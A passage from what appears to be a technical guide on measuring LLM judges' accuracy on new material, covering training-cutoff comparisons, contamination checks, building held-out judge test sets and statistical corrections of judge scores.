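Researchers usually estimate r from how often people agree. Two labellers who are each right on a share r of pairs, with independent errors, agree on a share r² + (1 − r)². If they agree on 77% of pairs, as in *TASTE*, r is about 87%. A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the labels, so the limit on measured accuracy is higher than the rate of human agreement. The limit would be higher still if the labels were more reliable than the opinions used to check them, which is plausible in *TASTE* because the labels came from confident researchers after discussion. But if labellers share the same mistakes, this method overestimates r.

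In peer review, an LLM judge may agree with people more than they agree with each other. Guo (2026) studied submissions to ICLR 2027 in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. Across 36,464 papers, one reviewer's rating had a Spearman correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two reviewers, compared with 0.23 for the third reviewer's ratings. The margin of error on this difference just includes zero.

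To compare the labels of an old and a new test set, researchers should have the same people relabel a random sample of each without seeing the original verdicts. Published agreement figures are a less reliable comparison because they depend on how the developers filtered the items. In *TASTE*, for example, discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Such a filter may also remove the closest comparisons, which are hard for both people and LLM judges. If developers filtered only the old set this way, the new set would have both noisier labels and harder items.

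### Comparing judges with different cutoffs

A judge may be less accurate on new items because they are harder or because it did not see them in training. Comparing two judges with different training cutoffs can help separate these explanations. The comparison needs items published before both cutoffs and items published between them.

| | Published before both cutoffs | Published between the cutoffs | Change |
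|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the early cutoff | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Judge with the late cutoff | 84% | 80% | −4 |

The late judge's training data could have included both groups of items, so its 4-point fall is an estimate of how much harder the newer items are. The early judge's training data could have included only the older group, so its 10-point fall combines this difference in difficulty with the lack of exposure to the newer items. The tester therefore attributes 10 − 4 = 6 points to exposure. The late judge's better overall performance does not matter, because the method compares each judge with itself. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

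Comparing the drops in accuracy of two judges with different training cutoffs assumes that the newer items are harder by the same amount for both. This assumption often fails because the judge with the later cutoff is usually the stronger model. If the newer items require longer chains of reasoning, accuracy might fall by 10 points for a weak judge and 4 for a strong one, even if neither had seen any of the items before. The 6-point difference would then be due entirely to difficulty.

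Judges also differ in how lenient they are. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of a sample of papers on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, did so for 12%. These papers were still under review, so neither model could have memorised the decisions. If a newer test set contained more good papers than an older one, a lenient judge's accuracy would tend to rise and a strict judge's would tend to fall, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference to exposure.

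The late judge may have seen less of the newer items than of the older ones, because people have had less time to copy and discuss them online. Part of its 4-point fall would then come from this difference in exposure, and the 6 points would underestimate the effect of novelty. If the verdicts depend on recent facts, the late judge benefits from knowing those facts even if it has never seen the items.

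A third group of items, published after both cutoffs, can test whether the 6 points come from exposure. Suppose these items are as hard as the middle group. If exposure is the cause, the late judge should fall from 80% to about 74% on them, while the early judge stays near 70%. If the late judge stays at 80%, its greater ability is the better explanation.

This comparison needs many items because it combines four accuracies. Detecting a 6-point effect with 80% probability requires about 1,450 items per period if the two judges' errors are unrelated. But both judges see the same items, so they will probably find many of the same ones difficult. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 730 items per period are enough.

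### What studies of cutoff dates have found

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, were the first to use training cutoffs in this way on a large scale. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, on programming and mathematics problems released over many years. Both models had the same cutoff, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the problems' official ratings. The models were more likely to solve problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only if the problems dated from before the cutoff. Difficulty alone would not easily explain why this link disappeared after the cutoff.

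*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example from forecasting, with two cutoffs. Nine models estimated the probability of events that had already been decided, such as whether two countries would agree a ceasefire by a certain date. Each question was graded by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

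| | Questions decided in October to December 2024 | Questions decided after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (cutoff September 2024) | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (cutoff around the end of 2024) | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek was much better than GPT-5.1 on questions whose outcomes could have been in its training data, and slightly worse on questions that were new to both. DeepSeek's score was about 0.09 worse on the new questions, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. A difference in ability cannot easily explain this pattern. The study also compared questions from before all nine training cutoffs with questions from after them. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, while the models' average score worsened from 0.11 to 0.24.

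Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, but this removed just 48% of the advantage on older questions. Telling a judge to ignore what it has learned is therefore unlikely to make an old test set work as a new one. Forecasting is a favourable case for the method, though, because knowing the outcome settles the question. A judge gains less from having seen a question if it still has to compare two new responses.

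The evidence on LLM judges themselves is much thinner. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested whether judges with cutoffs before, near and after the ICLR 2024 deadline rated accepted papers above rejected ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the latest cutoff, did best. But Claude 3 Haiku, which had the earliest, gave almost every paper the same score, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of exposure. The study also used only 16 groups of papers, and none from another year to show how the judges differed in general.

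*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several models rate company earnings calls and could barely separate the effect of training cutoff from other differences between the models. It therefore studied two models, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose exposure changed during 2024, and used five others as a control. The change was 0.020 for DeepSeek, which is small compared with the average deviation of 0.46, and Qwen showed no change.

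For older test sets, there may be no unexposed model to compare with. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined 12 models and 11 test sets and found nine sets that every model could have seen. In a larger collection of 69 models, the unexposed ones were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on one mathematics test changed from positive to negative when the researchers weighted the items differently.

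Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when the two samples differ. The judge in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) scored 0.674 on older mathematics papers and 0.702 on papers posted after the judge's release. The study attributes this gap to the source of many of the older papers, a collection that leaves out some of their files. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, compares older and newer tasks within easy, medium and hard groups, and finds no consistent advantage for tasks from before the cutoff. Grouping tasks by difficulty requires no second model but leaves few tasks in each group.

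A model may have seen the earlier material even if its score does not drop on newer material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models, including the one that wrote the questions, were on average 2.2 points more accurate on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. When the researchers instead removed words from the abstracts of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill the gaps, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. Turning the papers into questions had apparently hidden their connection to the memorised text. This matters for LLM judges because developers often use language models to write or rewrite test items.

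### Rewording the old items

A more direct test for memorisation is to reword the old items and see whether accuracy falls. The skill required stays the same, but the judge can no longer rely on the exact text. Since rewording may also make items harder, Xiao and Cheng subtract the change for a model that has not seen the test:

memorisation effect = (original − reworded, model under test) − (original − reworded, clean model).

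If a judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 78% and a clean judge's falls from 74% to 71%, the estimated effect of novelty is 7 − 3 = 4 points. The amount subtracted can be large. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the right ending for a passage, rewording lowered the accuracy of clean models by about 21 points.

Xiao and Cheng checked their method on models deliberately trained on test items. The average estimated effect was 18.7 points for these models and −1.2 for models trained only on legitimate data. The method missed models trained on the reworded items, giving an estimate of −9.1 points. Comparing reworded items with newly written equivalents did detect these models, with an effect of 33.4 points.

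Rewording test items requires more care when testing a judge, because the rewording must not change which response is better. This is easy to ensure for a mathematics question with a known answer but hard for an essay, where the wording is part of the quality. Rewording only the question is safest, but a judge that has memorised the responses may still recognise them.

Asking the judge whether it recognises an item is quicker but less reliable. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 papers that had already been decided, and it accepted all 11, when the expected number was 5. But it also reported recognising papers that first appeared months after its release.

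### Is the material of a different kind?

A tester can separate the effect of novelty from the effect of different material by writing new items that match the old set's subject, format and source of responses. Suppose the judge scores 80% on the old set, 78% on new items that match it and 70% on new items that don't. Novelty then accounts for at most about 2 points of the 10-point drop, and the other 8 come from the change in material, including any change in difficulty or labels.

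Accuracy may drop because a shortcut cue no longer predicts the verdict. Baselines that see only part of the input can reveal this. For pairs of responses, one baseline might always choose the longer response, and another might be a small classifier that reads the responses without the question. If such a baseline beats chance on the old set, that set contains a cue that predicts the verdict without the comparison the judge is supposed to make.

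The next step is to look at the judge's accuracy on the items that the baseline gets wrong. Suppose that choosing the longer response is right on 700 of 1,000 old pairs. The judge is right on 665 of these (95%) and on 185 of the other 300 (62%), which gives it 85% overall. If length predicts nothing in the new set, the baseline will be right on only half the pairs. With unchanged accuracy on each type of pair, the judge will score

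0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 62% = 78%.

A 7-point fall would therefore be unsurprising even if the judge had memorised nothing and the new items were no harder. The calculation does not prove that the judge uses length, because pairs with a longer correct response may be easier for other reasons. Proving it would take an experiment like Xu and Gao's with the agent logs.

Their results on another test, AFTraj, show how much accuracy can depend on the kind of material. In 108 of its 163 failed runs, the test's makers introduced an error. In the other 55, an AI agent went wrong by itself. GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier that saw only one step at a time each found the error in 50.3% of the runs. The classifier found 65.7% of the introduced errors but only 20.0% of the agent's own, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. GPT-4.1 was also right on 57% of the runs that the classifier got wrong, so it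 was not relying only on the words of a single step.

Switching from introduced errors to natural ones would lower the classifier's score by 46 points and raise GPT-4.1's by 6, whatever the age of the runs. The cause is not fully clear, because the subject changed along with the type of error. All the coding failures were introduced, while most of the agentic failures were natural. Among the 68 agentic failures alone, the classifier lost only 12.5 points, and the margin of error included zero.

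## How should a held-out test set for judges be built?

A drop in accuracy is much easier to explain if the test set's developers planned for the comparison from the start, because some material is hard to add later. A provider may have withdrawn the older models whose responses the developers need, and people who know how the judges scored can no longer label the items impartially. The steps below are in the order developers need to take them.

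### Fix the intended use

Developers should write down which questions the judge will see, which models will answer them, what form the verdict will take and what it is for. The best judge can depend on that purpose. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predicted how useful a reward model was in practice. Across 113 reward models, performance at picking the best of 16 responses had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

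RewardBench 2 scores were a poor guide to a reward model's value in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks beforehand. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, raised that average only to 54.5, while another that scored just 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The top-scoring reward model came from a different base model than the model being trained, and this seems to have mattered most. Other public test sets were just as misleading, so developers who need a judge for reinforcement learning should also do trial training runs.

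### Choose a date

New items should be written after the training cutoff of every judge being tested and, for a fine-tuned judge, after its training examples were collected. If a provider does not disclose a cutoff, the model's release date can be used instead. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, marks the models released before the problems became public.

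Writing test items after a model's release date keeps them out of its training data only if the model version is fixed, because a hosted service can update a model without changing its name. If the provider offers no fixed version, testers should keep the items offline until the day of the test. They should also turn off web search, since the judge may otherwise find solutions posted after its cutoff.

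Collecting enough new material usually works better than filtering an old test set by date, which can leave very few problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models' proofs for competition problems from before and after their cutoffs. All three did better on the older problems, by 0.4 to 1.0 marks out of 7, but only 29 problems, a fifth of the collection, were new to all of them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that results on such subsets can be noisy.

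### Find the questions

New questions can come from four main sources.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased prompts from users | Low for a company with its own service, though sorting takes work | High, if these users resemble the intended ones | Towards people who agree to share their prompts |
| Items written by hand | High for every question | Depends on the authors | Towards the authors' habits |
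| New examinations | Low for the questions, high for grading long answers | High for examinations, lower for other uses | Towards a few subjects and standard types of problem |
| Items written by a language model | Low | Uneven | Towards that model's habits, which related judges may share |

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label user prompts by quality and topic, then sorted them by hand. From about 3,000 good prompts of all kinds, they kept 1,865 for the final set. Such sorting makes the verdicts more reliable but the test less like real use, where many requests are vague or badly written.

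Someone other than the author needs to check hand-written questions. For *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a private collection of very hard mathematics problems, two experts had to solve each problem without seeing the author's solution. This catches ambiguities and wrong answers that the author missed, but it requires at least three experts per problem, including the author.

Exams come with questions and often official solutions, but someone still has to grade the models' answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that 13 experts needed four weeks to grade just over 5,000 proofs, or roughly 100 proofs per person per week. If only the final answer matters, a program can do most of the grading.

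Questions written by a language model are the cheapest. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that starts from a one-line description of a task. A "teacher" model lists the ways in which questions can vary, then writes questions for each combination. With N questions and S combinations, each combination gets at least N/S questions, rounded down. For questions about drug interactions, the teacher listed four levels of severity, two mechanisms and four types of patient, which makes 32 combinations. A test of 40 questions therefore covers every combination, including rare cases that a random sample of real questions might miss.

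Some combinations are unrealistic, however. One of the published examples concerns a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives.

Apartsin and Aperstein also give a real example of a memorising model that outranks a better one. They trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then answered all of them correctly, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 other questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

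CoEval is better suited to supplying questions for a judge test set than trusted verdicts. It ranks models without human labels by having a panel of LLM judges score the answers, and it gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest. This works if the judges make independent mistakes. When Apartsin and Aperstein added five bad judges that shared one error to a panel of four good ones, the bad judges received all the weight. On a test set labelled by such a panel, judges would score higher for sharing the panel's mistakes.

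### Why a late date is not enough

A recent question can still repeat an old problem. *MathArena* lists at least six problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination that resemble older posts on Quora or Stack Exchange. One post is about finding the bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the core of the exam's first problem.

Models can also reproduce text from their training data when they write test questions. None of 400 questions generated by CoEval shared a run of 13 words with 491 items from five public test sets, but Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that this does not show what was in any model's full training data. In the Skywork case, Llama had probably reproduced RewardBench prompts when it was meant to write new ones.

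*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of Nvidia models, describes a check that compares meaning instead of wording. A language model reads a training example and a test question, then looks for two kinds of leak. In answer leakage, solving the training problem gives the answer to the test question. In method leakage, the same method solves both problems, which differ only in numbers or surface details.

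Developers of a judge test set should remove questions with answer leakage. They can keep questions with method leakage if the intended use also consists of familiar types of problems, but they should label these questions so that testers can report the results on them separately.

Hand-written items can also be weakened by their authors' habits. An author who writes wrong solutions may always change a number near the end, or may write the correct solution a little more carefully than the wrong one. A judge could learn to recognise such a habit from a few examples, or may have already learned to from other test sets. Using several authors and limiting each to perhaps a tenth of the items reduces the risk. Taking the wrong responses from models' real mistakes removes the authors' habits from those responses.

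### Collect the responses

The test set needs responses from both older and current generators to questions the judge has seen and questions it hasn't, which gives four cells. For a fine-tuned judge, the seen questions can come from its training data. For a prompted judge, they have to be questions made public well before its training cutoff, which it has probably seen.

| | Older generators | Current generators |
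|---|---|---|
| **Seen questions** | A | B |
| **Unseen questions** | C | D |

The difference between A and C shows the effect of unseen questions with the same generators, and the difference between A and B shows the effect of newer generators on the same questions. A developer who had only A and D could not separate the two effects.

All four cells should contain fresh responses, so that no judge can have memorised them. Each pair should contain a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator, as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. But they chose questions separately for each generator, which probably made the strong models' set harder. Developers can avoid this by keeping a question only if an older and a current generator each gave at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Cells A and B then contain the same questions, as do C and D.

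A test set is harder for judges when its wrong answers contain natural mistakes rather than deliberate ones. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took some wrong responses from models answering normally and others from models told to include subtle errors. The reward models were worse at spotting the natural errors.

The choice of generators also affects which judge looks best. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank responses from its own base model or that model's relatives higher than other reward models did. RewardBench 2 therefore uses responses from 20 models. Developers of a new set should leave out responses from close relatives of the judges being tested or, if that is impossible, report the results for each model family separately.

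### Obtain the labels

Where an answer is checkable, a program can do the first pass and people can then check its work. RewardBench 2 uses a different procedure for each type of question:

- **Mathematics:** Several models answered each question, and the most common answer became the reference. A small language model compared the responses with it. Malik and colleagues then checked every item by hand, because differences in rounding and units often mislead automatic comparison.
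- **Precise instructions:** A program tested whether each response met the added constraint. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the constraint suited the prompt and that meeting it had not spoiled the response. They dropped the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.
- **Factuality:** GPT-4o labelled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.
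- **Safety:** They left out topics where people disagree about what a model should do, and checked every remaining item by hand.

The factuality labels are the least certain, because two language models can make the same mistake. Discarding disagreements also removes many of the questions that confuse language models, which are the ones an LLM judge is most likely to get wrong.

When no program can check the answer, labels have to come from expert opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues assigned four researchers to each of 45 research questions. Each researcher first scored three proposals alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The researchers then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. To check the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's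 discussion.

| Preferences | All levels of confidence | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% agreement | 59% agreement |
| After discussion | 49% agreement | 68% agreement |

Neither discussion nor the confidence filter helped much without the other. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points. Averaging two researchers' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the researchers learned something from talking to each other. In 17% of the disagreements, for example, one researcher had misread the proposal.

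The method is slow. Each researcher spent two and a half hours on every five questions, so the 45 questions took about 90 hours of expert time, or nearly an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final test.

A few proposals and one researcher also dominated the labels. Among the 166 pairs that passed the filters, one proposal appeared 40 times and one researcher supplied 66% of the labels. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs cut the set to 92 and the researcher's share to 41%. Developers can avoid discarding as many pairs by limiting the pairs per proposal and the labels per researcher before they start collecting labels.

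### What filtering for clear cases removes

Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. For proposals on the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but reduced the number of pairs from 58 to 18. Most of the lost pairs were close comparisons.

A test set of clear pairs will overstate a judge's accuracy if many of the pairs it faces in use are close. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones, and half of the pairs in use are close. Its accuracy will be 85% on the test but 72.5% in use. Developers should therefore label a random sample of pairs drawn before the close ones are filtered out, and report the results on it separately. Several people should label each pair in this sample, since one person's verdict on a close pair is unreliable.

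### Remove overlaps and balance the cues

The next step is to search for the test questions on the web and in any available training data. Language models can help. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses them to check multiple-choice tests for shortcuts, writing flaws and questions that are already online. In a comparison with human labels, GPT-5 with Google search was the most reliable at finding online copies. But each search sends part of a private question to an outside company, so test developers should search for key phrases instead of whole items and use services that promise not to keep the text.

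Developers need to balance shortcut cues, such as length and formatting, within each cell. Suppose the correct response is longer in 70% of the pairs. If each generator has answered each question several times, developers can often swap in other responses to the same questions until the correct response is longer in only half of the pairs. They can balance formatting the same way. They can then check for other cues by running a baseline that sees only the responses.

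Balancing a test set changes its natural mix of cues, so a judge's accuracy on it may differ from its accuracy in use. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is right and pairs where it is wrong lets users calculate the judge's accuracy for their own mix of pairs.

### Match the older questions to the new ones

The seen questions in cells A and B are useful for comparison only if they resemble the new ones in everything but age. Both sets should have the same subject, format and level, and the same people should label them during the same period. The older questions also need to have been public, because old questions from a company's private files would be unseen too, and comparing them with new ones would show nothing about memorisation.

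Developers should match the difficulty of old and new questions by how often people solve them, not by how often models do. Models may remember the answers to old questions, which makes those questions look easier than they are. Developers who matched by models' success rates would choose old questions that were harder for people, and could hide the effect they want to measure.

### Slow the ageing

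Once a judge test set is public, researchers quickly start using it to develop judges. RewardBench 2 came out in 2025, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) already uses 500 of its items to develop instructions for judges. It tests the instructions on the remaining items, which is sound practice. But anyone who later gave a judge those instructions and tested it on all of RewardBench 2 would get an inflated score.

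Private storage slows this process, but testing a hosted judge still means sending the items to its provider. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate computer screens, tests a model on its private part only if the service guarantees that it will not keep the data or will restrict how it uses them. It publishes only overall scores and records the exact version of the data, code, prompts and judge for each run.

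Developers can overfit to a test set even if they see only overall scores, as long as they can request them repeatedly. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a judge on 400 pairs, and the judge's true accuracy is 75% with each prompt. If errors are independent across prompts, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 79% on average. The inflation is smaller in practice, because most prompts lead to mistakes on the same pairs. Limiting each judge to one or two scored runs, and providing a separate set for choosing prompts, largely avoids the problem.

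Where a program can calculate the right answer, developers may not need to store private test items. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a public program that creates new electrical engineering cases by changing the numbers in public ones. A secret random seed determines the new numbers, so anyone can inspect the program without learning the new cases. Changing the numbers guards against memorised answers, but a system could still use a memorised method because the new cases have the same structure as the public ones.

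A marker string is a unique piece of text that developers attach to every item. If a model can reproduce the string, the items may have been in its training data. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a string t of 28 characters and also looks for near matches. For each piece of text w of the same length in a model's output,

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn w into t) / 28.

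A copy of the string with one wrong character scores about 0.96. AgentFairBench puts the same string in its public files and on its private items, so a match shows that the private items leaked only if the model's developers never had access to the public files. A separate string for the private items would give clearer evidence. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the items, because people can copy a question without the string.

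Replacing questions on a schedule limits how long any leak matters. According to *Position* (2026), the general test LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so all of them are replaced in about six months. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Developers of a judge test set can detect this by running one fixed judge, such as a downloaded open model, on every new batch.

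Developers should retire an item once a judge on the list could have trained on it, or if its marker string appears in a model's output. They can then publish it. After a few years, retired items can serve as the seen questions for the next test set, with labels from the same procedure.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check the questions or labels of a private test set, and its owner may have an interest in the results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this trade-off with a theoretical model. If B(t) is the validity of a test in period t, then

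B(t+1) = (1 − δ) · B(t) + A,

where δ is the share lost to exposure and improving models, and A is the validity added by new expert work and outside accountability. Publishing the items raises δ. Publishing the procedure, the labellers' qualifications and the contamination checks raises A. The paper therefore recommends secret items with open procedures, under an institution independent of the companies whose models it tests. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions and does not rest on measurements.

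A partial release can omit the most important part, which is how the labels were produced. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) introduces a Chinese test set for judges of safety and releases its prompts, responses and labels, along with the outputs of seven judges, but not the prompts or code that produced the reference labels. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the judges' scores but can't reproduce the labels.

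As a compromise, the owner of a private test set can let others inspect a random sample of its items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes that the owner first commit to the items, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one that would no longer match if the item changed. A public source of random numbers then determines which items the owner must reveal, so the owner can't pick the best ones. If 20 of 400 labels are wrong, a random sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The revealed items are no longer private and need replacing.

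*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar system for committing to scores and disclosing them later. In its pilot study, LLM judges changed some scores when they were no longer blind, which is a reason to keep generators' names out of the judge's prompt.

Providers' contract terms can also prevent outsiders from testing a judge. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines nine AI providers and finds six whose terms restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit some benchmarking, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI contain broader clauses about competing products. Testers should read the terms before they build a test around a particular judge.

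### A worked plan

Suppose an online tutoring company wants a judge to choose the better of two solutions to a mathematics problem, so that it can compare models it may adopt during 2027. Its shortlist has three hosted judges and one that it fine-tuned on public examination questions from 2022 to 2024. All four were complete by the end of December 2026, and the company fixes their versions on 15 January 2027. Teachers write the new test questions after that date.

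| Questions | Pairs from older generators | Pairs from current generators |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions from 2022 to 2024 | 400 | 400 |
| New questions on the same syllabus | 400 | 400 |
| Questions that users send from February 2027 | None | 400 |

The plan has 2,000 pairs but only 1,200 questions, because each examination question and each new question appears once in each column. Users' questions differ in kind from examination questions, so comparing the last two rows for current generators shows the effect of that difference, including any difference in difficulty. The company also collects 150 pairs on other questions to choose the judges' prompts.

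The teachers will need to write more than 400 questions, since some will be too easy or too hard to produce both correct and incorrect solutions. *The Open Proof Corpus* aimed for problems that models solved about half the time and monitored the success rate during collection. If 60% of the new questions are usable, the teachers must write about 670. Two other teachers solve each question without seeing the author's answer. At ten minutes per solution, this takes about 220 hours.

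With 400 pairs in each cell, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 66% between old and new questions. The comparison between generators is more sensitive because it uses the same questions. If a judge's results on two pairs with the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the company can detect a fall of about 7.5 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point fall between old and new questions would take about three times as many pairs, which may cost more than the information is worth.

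The company stores the new questions offline, with their own marker string, and allows each judge two scored runs per quarter. It replaces 100 of the 400 new questions every quarter. Its report should include:

- the intended use, and any part of it that the test leaves out
- the exact version of each judge, its stated cutoff or release date, and whether it had web access
- the source and date of the questions, the responses and the labels, listed separately
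- the generators, their success rates and any relation to the judges
- the number of items at each stage of filtering, with the reason for each removal
- the labelling procedure, the agreement between labellers before and after filtering, and the largest share of labels from one person
- the accuracy and consistent accuracy in each of the five cells, with margins of error that allow for repeated questions
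- the results of the cue baselines, and the judge's accuracy on pairs where the cue is wrong
- the overlap searches, the number of scored runs so far and the date of the next replacement.

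## How can judge scores be used when accuracy on new material is uncertain?

Retraining a judge, or giving it references and a search tool, can reduce its errors on new material but won't eliminate them. A team that still has to use the judge can treat its verdicts as imperfect measurements and estimate their error from a small set of human labels. Whether this works depends mostly on where the labels come from.

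### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and the team wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge will then accept

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

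Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

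A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 gives a score of 27% to a model that is right 10% of the time, and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time. The judge therefore overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Ordinary error bars don't account for this bias. In simulations with a similar judge, Lee and colleagues found that 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

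### When the error rates change

The correction fails if the judge's error rates on the new material differ from the ones the team measured. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 come from old material, and the true values on new material are 0.8 and 0.6. If half of the new answers are correct, the judge accepts

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%,

and the correction gives

(0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 57%.

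It removes only 3 of the 10 points of error. With the right error rates, it would give exactly 50%.

Lee and colleagues describe the correction as robust to distribution shift, but they assume that only the share of correct answers changes and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. New material often changes sensitivity and specificity too. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, one judge's specificity fell from 0.68 on a weak model's mathematics solutions to 0.17 on a strong model's. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. That helps only if the team knows which feature of the new material affects the error rates and has labels for each group.

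### Labelling a sample of the new material

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that does not need the judge's error rates. The judge marks all the new answers, people label a small sample of them, and

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample,

where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 new answers. In a sample of 200, it accepts 122 and people accept 102. The average difference is −0.10, so the estimate is 50%.

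The sample has to be drawn at random from the new material because the average difference can change from one set of answers to another. On old material with half the answers correct, the judge in the earlier example would accept 55%, which is 5 points too many. Subtracting 5 points from the 60% accepted on the new material would give 55%, which is still too high. The difference also depends on the share of correct answers, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. On an old set with only 25% correct answers, the same judge would accept 37.5%, which is 12.5 points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from 60% would give an estimate of 47.5% for the new material.

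A convenient sample of new answers can mislead in the same way. If people label only the answers that users complained about, the average difference describes those answers and not the other 9,800 or so.

With a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it less precise. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, the margin of error with 200 labels is about 7.5 points. Ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels would give 6.9 points. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

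estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 6.3 points. If the judge were still as accurate as it was on the old material, the margin would be 4.9 points.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. This limit matters most for the newest models, which few judges can outperform.

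The older correction can also give a less precise estimate than using the human labels directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both for the correction to be more precise, even in the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered methods and derive conditions under which the prediction-powered methods are strictly more precise.

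### Passing uncertain cases on

A corrected average does not show which verdicts are wrong, but some uses depend on individual verdicts. In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed a cascade in which a fine-tuned judge assessed every item and GPT-4 reassessed the half on which that judge was least confident. They measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's probabilities were on a few possible next words, then subtracted the same measure for the untuned base model to isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

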